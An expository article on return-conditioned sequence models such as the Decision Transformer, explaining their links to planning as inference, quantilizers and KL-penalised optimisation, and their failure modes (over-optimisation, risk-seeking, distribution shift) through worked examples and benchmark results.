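# Return-conditioned sequence models for decision-making and their over-optimisation failures

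## What a return-conditioned policy is and which failures are in question

A return-conditioned policy is a decision-making model that predicts the next action from the current situation and a stated total reward. It learns from records of past behaviour, each with the total reward that followed. To use it, someone states a high total, and the model outputs the actions that went with a total that high in the records. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021, and people now train language models and robots by related methods. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can choose actions over time to collect reward. Much of reinforcement learning depends on searching for the action with the highest estimated value, but this approach omits that search. It is an open question whether it therefore avoids the search's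 known failures.

### A small decision problem

In a simple example, a walker moves between four places on a map: A, B, C and a goal, G. Roads lead from A to B and C, from B to G, and from C to A and B. The walker's place is the *state*, and the choice of road is the *action*. The *reward* at each step is 0 if the walker is at the goal and −1 otherwise. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one walk. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, so shorter walks have higher returns. The *return-to-go* at a given step is the part of the return still to come. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced its method with a similar shortest-path problem.

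Suppose the walker tosses a coin wherever there are two roads. The coin-tossing is then the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced the data (in practice often a mixture of several). Walks from A come out like this:

| Walk | Return | Share of walks |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, G | −2 | 1/2 |
| A, C, B, G | −3 | 1/4 |
| A, C, A, B, G | −4 | 1/8 |
| anything longer | −5 or lower | 1/8 |

Now suppose that nobody may walk the roads again, so a better policy has to be learned from the records of old walks. This is *offline reinforcement learning*, which means learning from a fixed dataset without being able to try an action and see what happens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives examples of where this is useful. A hospital cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a firm with ten years of transaction logs may want a better pricing rule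 without experimenting on its customers.

### Two ways to use the record

One way is to estimate values. The *value* of an action is the return to expect after taking it. In the coin-tosser's file, walks that went from A to B always had a return of −2, and walks that went from A to C averaged −4, so a method that compared these averages would go to B. Value methods usually work backwards from the goal instead, setting the value of each action to its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. At C the best action is to take the road to B, so going from A to C has a value of −3. That is still lower than −2, so the method goes to B.

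The other way skips values and uses supervised learning (fitting a predictor to labelled examples) to predict the recorded action from the state and return-to-go. At A with −2 to go, the recorded action is always the road to B. If the user sets the *target return* to −2, the model therefore outputs B, without ever having compared B with C. With a target of −3 it outputs C, because the only recorded walk with that return went to C first. At C, with −2 now to go, it outputs B. No recorded walk from A has a return of −1, so a lookup table would have no entry for that target. A neural network would still output an action, but its training does not constrain which one.

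How much the stated return adds depends a good deal on the rule that produced the logged data. In a simulation by Rawat, a retailer with 30 units of perishable stock sets a price from 1 to 10 in each of 20 periods, and seven methods learn a pricing rule from logged sales. Fitted Q-iteration, a value method with no safeguard against poorly supported estimates, earned 24.7% of what the best possible rule earns. Three value methods that avoid actions rarely found in the log earned about 92%. A return-conditioned network earned 97.0%, but *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the whole log with no return stated, earned 96.8% because the logged prices already came from a sensible rule.

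Chen and colleagues' results on three simulated robots show a case where stating a return does help. On data from a single middling policy, their model and behaviour cloning both average 61.4, on a scale where 100 is an expert. On the training history of an agent that had reached that middling level, which mixes good and bad runs, their model averages 62.0 and behaviour cloning 22.9. Each score rests on only three training runs, but the gap on the mixed data is wide. Conditioning on return lets the model pick out the good runs in a mixed record, which makes little difference when the runs are all similar.

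### Where the idea came from

The idea of planning by assuming success and reasoning back to the actions is much older than these models. Botvinick and Toussaint, in *Planning as inference* (2012), trace it to machine-learning research of the 1980s. The agent they describe has a probability model of actions, outcomes and rewards. It assumes that it will receive reward and infers which actions make that assumption most plausible.

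In a version published in 2003, Attias fixed a start, a goal and a number of steps, and inferred the most probable actions in between. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that those actions need not have the highest expected reward, and that the number of steps was arbitrary. They treated the length of the episode as unknown, with longer episodes less probable. They proved that, with this change, the policy that makes reward most probable is the policy with the highest expected return, where later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

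Their algorithm alternates two steps. It first computes the probability of each action in each state under the current policy, assuming that reward arrives. In the standard form, it then uses those probabilities as the new policy and repeats. Later work calls a single pass *success conditioning*, which means imitating the actions of trajectories that met a yes-or-no success criterion. The convergence to an optimal policy that Botvinick and Toussaint describe comes from repeating the two steps, so a single pass does not guarantee an optimal policy. Toussaint and Storkey preferred a greedier second step, which takes the best action in each state, because it converged faster.

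*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) brought this and related work, previously known by names such as Kalman duality and maximum entropy reinforcement learning, into one framework. A binary variable marks whether each step is optimal, and the planner conditions on every step being optimal. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the main advantage of the inference view is that it can learn from data collected by a different policy without the high-variance corrections that such learning may otherwise need.

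Three papers from December 2019 proposed training return-conditioned policies by plain supervised learning. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made reward an input to the network, whereas earlier methods had predicted it. The network receives commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and trains on its own past behaviour, since any stretch of that behaviour correctly demonstrates how to get the reward it got. A single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples, one for each pair of start and end times. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments, and Schmidhuber reports that even this pilot version beat traditional algorithms on certain hard problems. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) uses the same observation: a poor trajectory is perfect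 supervision for a policy that aims only to match its reward. According to the paper, the policy still has to generalise to rewards higher than those in its data, which it might manage in some cases and not in others.

In June 2021 Chen and colleagues applied the recipe with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which processes a trajectory as a sequence, much as it would text. Their Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 across nine robot-locomotion datasets, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, the main value-based method they tested it against. They wrote in the abstract that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions". Russo (2026) quotes that sentence in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* and notes that later work found fundamental limits to the claim, especially where outcomes involve chance. Some later methods use value estimates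 again. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes variants that replace the raw return with a value-based target, or change the training loss using a separate estimate of how good each action is.

The family has spread well beyond game and locomotion benchmarks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls it "reinforcement learning via supervised learning" and notes that the stated outcome can be a reward or a goal, such as a position for a robot's gripper. In language modelling, Russo sees the same principle in the common practice of fine-tuning a model on its own highest-scoring answers, and in training reasoning models on their own worked solutions that reached the right answer.

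### Three failures

*Over-optimisation* can occur when the measured reward, called the *proxy reward*, differs from the true objective, and optimisation of the proxy continues after the true objective starts to fall. Suppose a courier firm pays its drivers for each parcel they scan as delivered. At first, more scans mean more parcels delivered. But if the firm raises the bonus far enough, drivers start to scan parcels that are still in the van.

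*Tail-seeking* is a preference for actions with a better chance of an extreme outcome over actions with a better average. In a version of the walker's map with a ferry from A, the ferry gives a return of −1 on one day in ten and −20 on the other nine. Every recorded trip with a return of −1 used the ferry, so a policy that copies those trips takes it too. The ferry's average return is −18.1, compared with −2 by road.

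A method that maximises expected return with correct estimates would take the road. Tail-seeking arises when a method aims at something other than average return, and Levine derives one case from planning as inference. When outcomes are random, the plain version of his framework values an action by a kind of soft maximum over what may follow, so one very good possibility can outweigh many likely bad ones. He calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking and gives a modification that removes it.

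*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which a policy is used and those in its training data. For example, a shop's logs might contain only prices from 5 to 10, while a model fitted to them predicts very high revenue at 40. A policy that maximises predicted revenue would charge 40, because the logs contain no sales at that price to check the prediction against.

In problems with many steps, errors spread to earlier steps because a value method copies its estimate for the best next action into the value of the step before. Rawat cites 2019 experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues in which standard value-based algorithms, trained on a fixed dataset, did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced the data, and more data widened the gap.

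The three failures can occur together, but they call for different remedies. A few trials at a price of 40 would fix the shop's problem but not the courier firm's, because the firm's measure is wrong even in situations its data covers. The ferry's failure can occur without a wrong measure or a gap in the data, since every number in its record is correct.

### Staying close and selecting hard

A common measure of how near a policy stays to normal behaviour is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It is the average, over the choices the new policy makes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each choice is under the new policy than under the old one. The coin-tosser at A takes the road to B half the time, while the policy with a target of −2 always takes it. That is twice as often, and the base-two logarithm of two is 1, so the divergence is one bit. The divergence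 is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the new policy ever does something the old one never did. It doesn't measure the consequences of those choices, so a sensible walker and a reckless one can both be one bit away from the coin-tosser.

Conditioning is meant to keep the divergence small without an enforced limit. A model trained only to imitate recorded actions is unlikely to output one that differs greatly from them, and it contains no value estimate whose errors a search could exploit. Russo gives the strongest version of this argument. He proves that a policy conditioned exactly on a yes-or-no success signal does no worse than the behaviour policy by that signal, and that when it does no better, it has hardly changed from the behaviour policy. The theorem assumes exact conditioning, which a network trained on a finite dataset and given a numerical target only approximates.

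The concern is that asking for a rare outcome is itself a severe form of selection. The best trajectory in a thousand may owe its high return to good choices, luck or a measurement error, and the return alone does not show which. Russo points out that conditioning on success selects for "lucky draws" from the environment as well as for the actions, and that a policy that imitates the actions cannot re-create the luck. He also warns that conditioning on a return above some threshold can make the improvement larger at the risk of departing from the true objective.

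Requests for rare outcomes are not unusual. One target that Schmidhuber suggested in 2019 is twice the highest total reward ever achieved. No recorded trajectory has a return that high, so the model has no examples to stay close to at that target.

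## Working out what conditioning on a high outcome asks for

If some recorded trajectories reached the target return, probability theory determines what the model should output. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model would output each action's share among the recorded trajectories that passed through the same state with the same return still to come. In some cases, even this ideal model takes bad gambles when conditioned on a high return.

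### The conditioned policy by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use it to split each share into three parts:

new probability of an action = behaviour policy's probability of the action × chance of the outcome after that action ÷ chance of the outcome overall

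In symbols, with s for the state, a for the action, g for the return-to-go and β for the behaviour policy:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) ÷ P(g | s)

The coin-tossing walker at A goes to C half the time, and half of those walks have a return of −3. No walk that starts by going to B has that return, so a quarter of all walks from A have it. Conditioning on a target of −3 therefore makes the probability of going to C (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ 1/4 = 1, and the probability of going to B zero.

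An action gains probability if the outcome is more common after it than on average. If the outcome is equally common after every action, the policy stays as it was. An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero at every target, because the formula multiplies the action's existing probability.

The probability of the outcome after an action also depends on later choices, which in this formula are made by the behaviour policy. In beginners' chess games, for instance, a queen sacrifice that wins only with an exact follow-up rarely leads to a win. Conditioning on a win therefore makes the sacrifice less likely, even if the new policy would find the follow-up. A value-based method that assumes the best later choices can give the sacrifice the value it has when the follow-up is played.

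### Turning reward into an event

Planning as inference uses the same rule, but it also needs an event to condition on, such as a won game, and a reward is only a number. According to *What is value*, Cooper and Shachter addressed this early on by replacing reward with an extra random variable, so that maximising reward became maximising the probability of a desired observation. Later authors have linked that probability to reward in different ways.

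Toussaint and Storkey link reward to probability linearly. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each as the chance that a yes-or-no reward variable is yes, so a rescaled reward of 0.3 becomes a 30% chance. The probability of a yes after an action is proportional to the action's value. Conditioning on a yes weights each action's old probability by the action's value, so an action worth twice as much gets twice the weight.

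Todorov's (2008) *General duality between optimal control and estimation* uses an exponential link. A system's *passive dynamics* are the probabilities with which it moves from state to state without control. A controller can choose different probabilities, but it cannot enable moves that are impossible under the passive dynamics. The penalty for each step is the sum of a term for the current state and the KL divergence of the chosen probabilities from the passive ones.

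The optimal controller multiplies the passive probability of each next state by exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost still to come from that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Todorov shows that exp(−v) obeys the same equation as the probability of future measurements in a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring hidden states from noisy data. The equation is linear, so it can be solved without searching over controls. Only some control problems have such a counterpart in estimation, and in Todorov's class the controller can actually change the probabilities of the next states.

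The yes-or-no variable in Levine's framework marks a step as optimal with probability exp(reward). A step with a reward of 0 is certain to be optimal, a step with −1 has a 37% chance and a step with −2 has a 14% chance. The definition needs rewards of zero or less, but rewards with an upper limit can be made to fit by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. The definition is convenient because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the chance that every step is optimal is exp(return).

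Conditioning on every step being optimal therefore multiplies each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its return, which is called *exponential tilting*. The coin-tosser's best walk, A to B to G, makes up 50% of the walks from A before tilting and 82% afterwards. Levine finds the policy by working backwards from the last step, computing the probability that all remaining steps are optimal given each state and action. He then uses Bayes' rule to condition the choice of action on that outcome. For simplicity, he assumes all actions are equally likely beforehand, since the reward can account for any other starting policy.

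Shifting and rescaling returns affect exponential and linear weights differently. Adding 5 to every return has no effect on exponential weights, while doubling every return makes them much more uneven. Linear weights don't change when every return is doubled, but adding a positive constant brings them closer together.

### Exact returns, thresholds and tilting

Suppose an agent has ten plans, with returns of 1, 2, ..., 10, and the behaviour policy picks each plan equally often. The returns are deterministic. The user can ask for an exact return, as with a Decision Transformer, ask for a return of at least some value (*threshold conditioning*), or weight each plan by exp(return).

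The table compares them. With natural logarithms the unit of KL divergence is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

| Request | Mean return | KL from the behaviour policy (nats) | Largest increase in any plan's probability | Mean return minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 0 | none | 5.5 |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 10 times | 7.70 |
| At least 9 | 9.5 | 1.61 | 5 times | 7.89 |
| Tilting by exp(return) | 9.42 | 1.26 | 6.3 times | 8.16 |

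Conditioning on an exact return selects plans that match that return, even when others would earn more. A target of exactly 8 rules out the plans with returns of 9 and 10, as well as the plan with a return of 1. Exact conditioning therefore leads to the best plan only if the user already knows the best return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, an exactly conditioned policy is optimal if the target equals the best achievable return and the behaviour policy sometimes reaches it.

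Conditioning on "at least 9" keeps two plans and gives each a probability of one half. If a request keeps trajectories with a total probability of P and drops the others, each kept trajectory becomes 1/P times as probable, so the KL divergence is ln(1/P). This is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, for two plans in ten, and 6.9 nats for the best one in a thousand.

#### Thresholds and quantilizers

A *quantilizer* is a rule that samples from the best fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the single best option. Kolb points out in the project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* that threshold conditioning does the same when the agent fully determines the trajectory. The fraction q is the probability that the behaviour policy meets the threshold, so conditioning on "at least 9" gives a quantilizer with q = 1/5. If the threshold is the highest return available, the rule becomes ordinary maximisation.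 With a lower threshold, the selected plans are more like the behaviour policy's usual ones.

Kolb calls the threshold version slightly restrictive. With ten distinct returns, for example, a threshold can keep 10% or 20% of the plans but not 15%. A general quantilizer could reach 15% by keeping the best plan and halving the weight of the second-best.

With the threshold, no plan can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was, which also limits how much more harm a quantilizer can do than its base distribution. But the threshold needs a KL divergence of 1.61 nats to reach a mean return of 9.5, while a slightly stronger tilt, by exp(1.1 × return), needs only 1.35. That tilt makes the top plan 6.7 times as probable as before, and about one time in nine it picks a plan with a return below 9.

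#### Tilting and penalised reward maximisation

Exponential tilting is the exact solution to a familiar problem, which is to maximise the mean return minus the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Write p for the behaviour policy's distribution over plans, R for the return, and Z for the average of exp(R) under p. The tilted distribution is p* = p × exp(R) ÷ Z. For any other distribution q, writing out the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

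KL(q, p*) = KL(q, p) − mean return under q + ln Z

and rearranging gives

mean return under q − KL(q, p) = ln Z − KL(q, p*)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is largest when q = p*, where it equals ln Z. In the example, this maximum over all distributions on the ten plans is 8.16, the tilted policy's figure in the last column of the table.

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses an objective of reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a default policy, where λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. As λ approaches zero, the objective becomes plain reward maximisation, and as λ grows without limit, only the penalty matters. The solution tilts the default policy by exp(R/λ).

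This makes it hard to treat conditioning as an alternative to reward maximisation in general. In a deterministic environment, conditioning on Levine's optimality variable is equivalent to maximising reward with a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. Kolb notes that developers who train language models against a learned reward usually optimise a penalised objective like this. He says people don't usually consider this approach a promising way to limit optimisation, and he treats it as the baseline to improve on.

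One reason to expect a difference is that a threshold and tilting respond differently to an extreme return. Suppose we add an eleventh plan with a return of 20. Conditioning on "at least 9" now keeps three plans and gives the new one a third of the probability, while tilting by exp(return) gives it more than 99.9%. If the 20 is real, tilting favours a much better plan, but if it is a recording error, tilting puts nearly all the probability on the error.

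Kolb also describes a formula that varies smoothly between threshold conditioning and tilting. It replaces the sharp threshold with an S-shaped curve centred on the threshold. As the curve gets steeper, the result approaches threshold conditioning. As the threshold moves far above every available return, the result approaches tilting, because only the curve's lower tail matters and that tail is nearly exponential. In between, the method works like tilting by a return with a soft cap at the threshold.

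A model that takes exact returns can also be used for the other requests if the user draws the target return at random. To get "at least 9", the user draws from the recorded returns of 9 or more, in proportion to how often each occurs. To get the tilted distribution, the user draws from all recorded returns, in proportion to each return's frequency times its exponential.

### Adding chance

Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, which the behaviour policy takes equally often. The safe action always gives a return of 1. The gamble gives a return of 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 0.75. To maximise average return, the agent should always take the safe action.

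| Request | Chance of taking the gamble | Mean return of the selected trajectories | Mean return when the policy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| At least 1 | 20% | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| At least 3 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Tilting by exp(return) | 68% | 2.09 | 0.83 |

Conditioning on a return of at least 3 always leads to the gamble, because only the gamble ever pays 3. Conditioning on at least 1 mostly leads to the safe action, which meets the threshold every time, while the gamble meets it one time in four. Exponential tilting favours the gamble. It gives the safe action a weight of exp(1), about 2.7, and the gamble a quarter of exp(3) plus three quarters of exp(0), about 5.8.

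Tilting and conditioning on a return of at least 3 both give a lower average return than the behaviour policy, which picks at random. This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, because the theorem is about the success rate and not the average return. For tilting, success means that a trajectory is counted as optimal, which happens with probability exp(payoff − 3), where subtracting 3 keeps the probability from exceeding 1. The behaviour policy's trajectories are optimal 21% of the time and the tilted policy's 24%.

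The two columns of returns differ because conditioning also selects for luck. Levine writes the conditioned distribution as a product of the starting state, the environment's response to each action, and the choice of each action, all conditioned on optimality. Only the choice of action carries over when the policy runs. The gamble pays off 87% of the time in the tilted distribution, but still only 25% of the time when the policy runs.

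Levine explains that conditioning on a high outcome amounts to assuming that the agent can change the environment's odds, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the true odds. This assumption holds in Todorov's control problems, where the controller chooses the odds and incurs a penalty for changing them, but not for someone buying a lottery ticket, who cannot change the odds. The problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, because each action has only one possible result, which conditioning cannot alter. Russo's example is text generation, where choosing a word always adds that word to the text.

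How strongly tilting favours gambles depends on λ. When λ is large, tilting values an action at roughly its average return plus the variance of that return divided by 2λ, so a wider spread of outcomes raises the action's value. In the example, tilting by exp(R/λ) favours the gamble when λ is below about 3.8 and the safe action above that. Theodorou and Todorov connect KL-penalised control with older work on risk-sensitive control, which deals directly with this kind of preference.

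Toussaint and Storkey's linear link does not produce this preference, because it weights each action by its average payoff. Dividing the payoffs by 3 to fit them between 0 and 1 makes the safe action worth 1/3 and the gamble worth 1/4, so the conditioned policy takes the gamble 43% of the time. This is only a small improvement, which is presumably why their method needs many rounds or a greedier update.

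Kolb observes that ordinary tilting can only err towards too much risk, while threshold conditioning can also err towards too much caution. If the gamble paid 3 half the time, its average would be 1.5, and an agent that maximised average return would always take it. An agent conditioned on a return of at least 1 would still choose the safe action two times in three, because any return above 1 counts the same as 1.

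Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two similar examples that show how little randomness it takes for conditioning on a high return to fail. In one, the first action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the second gives 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing (they use a general small number in place of the 1%). The behaviour policy takes both equally often. A target of 1 leads to the second action every time, for an average reward of 0.01, even though each action's reward is certain or nearly certain. A target of 0.99 would have led to the first action every time.

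In their other example, no target return produces the best policy. A good action gives a return of 1 with a probability of 99% and a bad action does so with a probability of 1%, but the behaviour policy takes the good action only 1% of the time and the bad action otherwise. The two actions therefore account for equal shares of the trajectories with a return of 1. A policy conditioned on that return takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always taking the good action would average 0.99. Conditioning still improves greatly on the behaviour policy, which averages about 0.02. The shortfall arises because the behaviour policy strongly favours the bad action, and one round of conditioning only partly corrects for this.

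### Holding the odds fixed

Levine corrects the risk-seeking by allowing only distributions in which the starting state and the environment's responses keep their true probabilities. Among those, he picks the one closest to the tilted distribution in KL divergence. Approximating one distribution by the closest member of a restricted family is called *variational inference*.

In the earlier calculation, the value of an action was its immediate reward plus the logarithm of the average of exp(value) over the possible next states. With the odds fixed, it is the immediate reward plus the plain average of the value over those states. This lowers the gamble's value from ln 5.8 (about 1.75) to 0.75, while the safe action's value stays at 1. The policy still chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their value, so it now takes the gamble 44% of the time and averages 0.89, slightly more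 than the behaviour policy.

The repaired policy still gambles fairly often when λ is 1 because a difference of 0.25 is small relative to λ. At λ = 0.1 it takes the gamble less than 8% of the time, and as λ approaches zero it always takes the safe action. Ordinary tilting always takes the gamble in that limit, so lowering λ to put more weight on return improves the repaired policy but makes the original worse.

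The repaired policy no longer matches conditioning exactly. It approximates the tilted distribution as closely as any policy can, but a gap remains. In the example, ln Z is 1.45, while the repaired policy's mean return minus its KL divergence is 0.88. Reaching 1.45 would require changing the gamble's odds, which no policy can do. Levine concedes that departing from the convenient framework of probabilistic models is perhaps a bit unsatisfying.

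The repair also makes the method somewhat more complicated, which may matter more in practice. Weighting each recorded trajectory by exp(return) and imitating the actions is enough to learn the tilted policy. The repaired policy requires estimating the average return after each action *before* taking the exponential. The policy can then exploit errors in these value estimates, as it can in value-based methods.

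Quantilizers have a similar difficulty. Kolb notes that a quantilizer, as originally proposed, ranks whole policies by their expected results, so luck averages out before the ranking. In the safe-or-gamble example, a quantilizer that ranked the two actions by average return and kept the better half would always choose the safe one. To Kolb, it seems infeasible to break this version down into separate choices at each step. He would instead adapt an existing algorithm that already includes Levine's correction, though he says a threshold would ideally need further adjustments.

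### Unknown odds

The odds are known in all these examples. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticises the inference view for how it handles environments the agent has yet to learn about. In the paper's example, an agent chooses repeatedly from a long list of actions. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1.

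If many rounds remain, the agent should try the unknown action immediately. At worst, it gets −2 instead of 1 in a single round, a loss of 3, while at best it gains an extra 1 in every round from then on.

An agent that follows the inference view is very slow to try the unknown action. If both possibilities are equally likely, the action's average payoff is 0. With λ = 1, the agent gives it a weight of exp(0) = 1 and gives every other action a weight of about 2.7. With 100 actions, the agent picks the unknown one about 0.4% of the time, so trying it once takes 270 rounds on average. *Thompson sampling*, an older method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, would try it half the time.

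O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the inference view's "posterior" generally isn't closely related to the agent's actual probability that an action is optimal, which is one half in the example. They accept that the approach has produced algorithms that work well where exploration isn't the bottleneck, and they propose a small modification that provably performs well.

Their objection is separate from the problem with the gamble. The gamble's odds stay at one in four however often the agent plays, so averaging over its outcomes is right. But a single trial of the unknown action shows the agent which of two possible payoffs that action always gives, and averaging over the two leaves out the value of learning this. Holding the environment's odds fixed, as Levine does, therefore doesn't answer the objection.

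An agent that learns from a fixed record can't run the trial, but it has a related weakness because its conditioned policy depends on the proportions in the record and not on the number of trajectories. One win in four recorded gambles leads to the same policy as 250 wins in 1,000, although the first could easily be a fluke.

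## Training and running a return-conditioned model

Bayes' rule gives the exact conditioned policy if we know how often each return follows each action. A Decision Transformer has to approximate that policy from a finite set of recorded trajectories.

### From trajectories to tokens

Suppose a market stall has four crates of strawberries to sell in three days. Each morning the seller chooses a low price of £10 a crate or a high price of £20. The state is the day and the number of crates left, and the reward is the day's takings. One recorded trajectory might look like this:

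| Day | Return-to-go | Crates left | Recorded price | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | low | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | high | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | low | 10 |

Chen and colleagues turn each step into three *tokens*, the items that a transformer reads in sequence. The tokens are the return-to-go, the state and the action, so this trajectory becomes 50, 4 crates, low; 30, 2 crates, high; 10, 1 crate, low. The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of rewards because the action should depend on the return still wanted, which can't be determined from past rewards alone.

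The network reads the last K steps, which make up 3K tokens. Each kind of token has its own learned layer, which converts it into a vector of a common length, and another learned vector marks the time step. The transformer combines information across positions through *attention*, in which each position takes an average of the other positions' contents, weighted by how relevant it computes them to be. A causal mask hides all later positions. When the network predicts the price on day 2, it can use the price on day 1 but not the price on day 2 or anything after it, so its only information about the future comes from the return-to-go.

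### The loss

At each state token, the network outputs a prediction of the action that follows. When there is a fixed list of actions, the loss is the average of the negative log-probabilities of the recorded actions:

loss = −(1/K) × Σ log π(aₜ | returns-to-go and states up to step t, actions before step t)

If the network gives the stall's three recorded prices probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.34. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this number. The loss does not favour high returns, so a trajectory that earned £5 counts as much as one that earned £50. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the states and returns, but this did not improve performance.

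For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the model is trained to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action. This makes it output the average of the recorded actions, which can be a bad action even if every recorded one was good. If half the fast drivers in a dataset passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average is to drive straight into it. This version of the model therefore approximates the mean of the conditioned policy and loses the rest of the distribution.

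### Running the model

To run the model, the user chooses a target return. The network receives the target and the first state, and outputs an action. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target, adds the new tokens to the sequence, drops any that are more than K steps old, and repeats until the episode ends.

At the stall, a run with a target of £50 might go like this:

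| Day | Target | Crates left | Model's price | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | low | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 | high | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | high | 0 |

Rain on day 1 keeps sales to one crate, so the target falls by only £10. On day 2 the stall sells two crates at the high price, which leaves a target of zero with one crate still to sell. In the record, takings are zero on a final day when the last crate didn't sell, and that happens more often at the high price. The model therefore outputs the high price, and the crate goes to waste. The stall has taken exactly £50, although it could probably have sold the last crate for another £10.

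This failure comes from conditioning on an exact return, and a reward maximiser would not have it. A higher target would avoid it here, but targets above any return in the training data cause other problems.

### The results of 2021

Chen and colleagues tested the model on four Atari games. They trained it on 500,000 steps, or 1% of those an earlier agent had recorded while learning to play. Scores were scaled so that 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a professional gamer. The main value-based method they compared it with was Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that the data don't support.

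| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Decision Transformer scored far lower than CQL on Qbert and about the same or higher on the other games. Its lead on Breakout is uncertain because the standard deviation across the three training runs was 97.5.

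The Decision Transformer originally outscored CQL on robot locomotion, 74.7 to 63.9, but a later comparison reversed the result. Chen and colleagues had taken the CQL scores from the paper that introduced CQL. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on the same three robots and reported averages of 83.6 for CQL and 77.5 for the Decision Transformer. CQL's average was about 20 points higher than in 2021, while the Decision Transformer's was about 3 points higher. The original lead therefore seems to have come more from low CQL scores than from an advantage of conditioning.

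A third test, Key-to-Door, had a long delay between an action and its reward. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It receives a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. When trained on 10,000 recorded trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%.

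CQL has to pass the value of the key backwards through every intermediate step, whereas the return-to-go labels the first step directly with the final outcome. Behaviour cloning on the successful trajectories alone is a much simpler method that uses the same label, and it reached 95.1%. On this task, therefore, the transformer and the numerical target gave no improvement over filtering the trajectories.

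### A transformer or a plain network

In *RvS* (short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning"), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) examined which parts of these methods matter. They trained a two-layer feedforward network, which has no attention, to predict actions. In every group of environments they considered, this network was competitive with the best results of much more complex methods, including transformers. The network's size or regularisation mattered a good deal, as did the choice of what to condition on. The methods were comparatively weak on data from random behaviour.

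The main evidence on the other side is an Atari test by Chen and colleagues. When they cut the transformer's input to a single step, its Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and its Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that a longer history helps the network identify which of the many policies in a mixed record produced the actions. The test shows that history helps on these games, but not that a transformer has to process it. On simulated robot-arm tasks, Bhargava and colleagues gave the Decision Transformer only one step of input, and it still succeeded in almost 90% of attempts.

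When Bhargava and colleagues gave the Atari model five times as much data, its average score rose to 2.5 times its earlier level. Adding parameters without adding data had little effect and may have hurt performance. With more data, larger models did somewhat better than small ones.

### Predicting actions or whole trajectories

A Decision Transformer outputs an action without predicting what will follow. Janner, Li and Levine's Trajectory Transformer, also from 2021, predicts states and rewards as well, so it can generate possible futures and search among them. It first rounds each number to one of a fixed set of levels. To choose an action, it extends several candidate trajectories at a time, keeps those with the highest predicted returns, and executes the first action of the best one. It then plans again from the new state.

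The search can exploit overestimated returns, a problem that conditioning was supposed to avoid. Drawing candidates from a model of the recorded data reduces this problem because very unusual plans rarely appear among them. But a longer search is more likely to select a plan whose return is overestimated.

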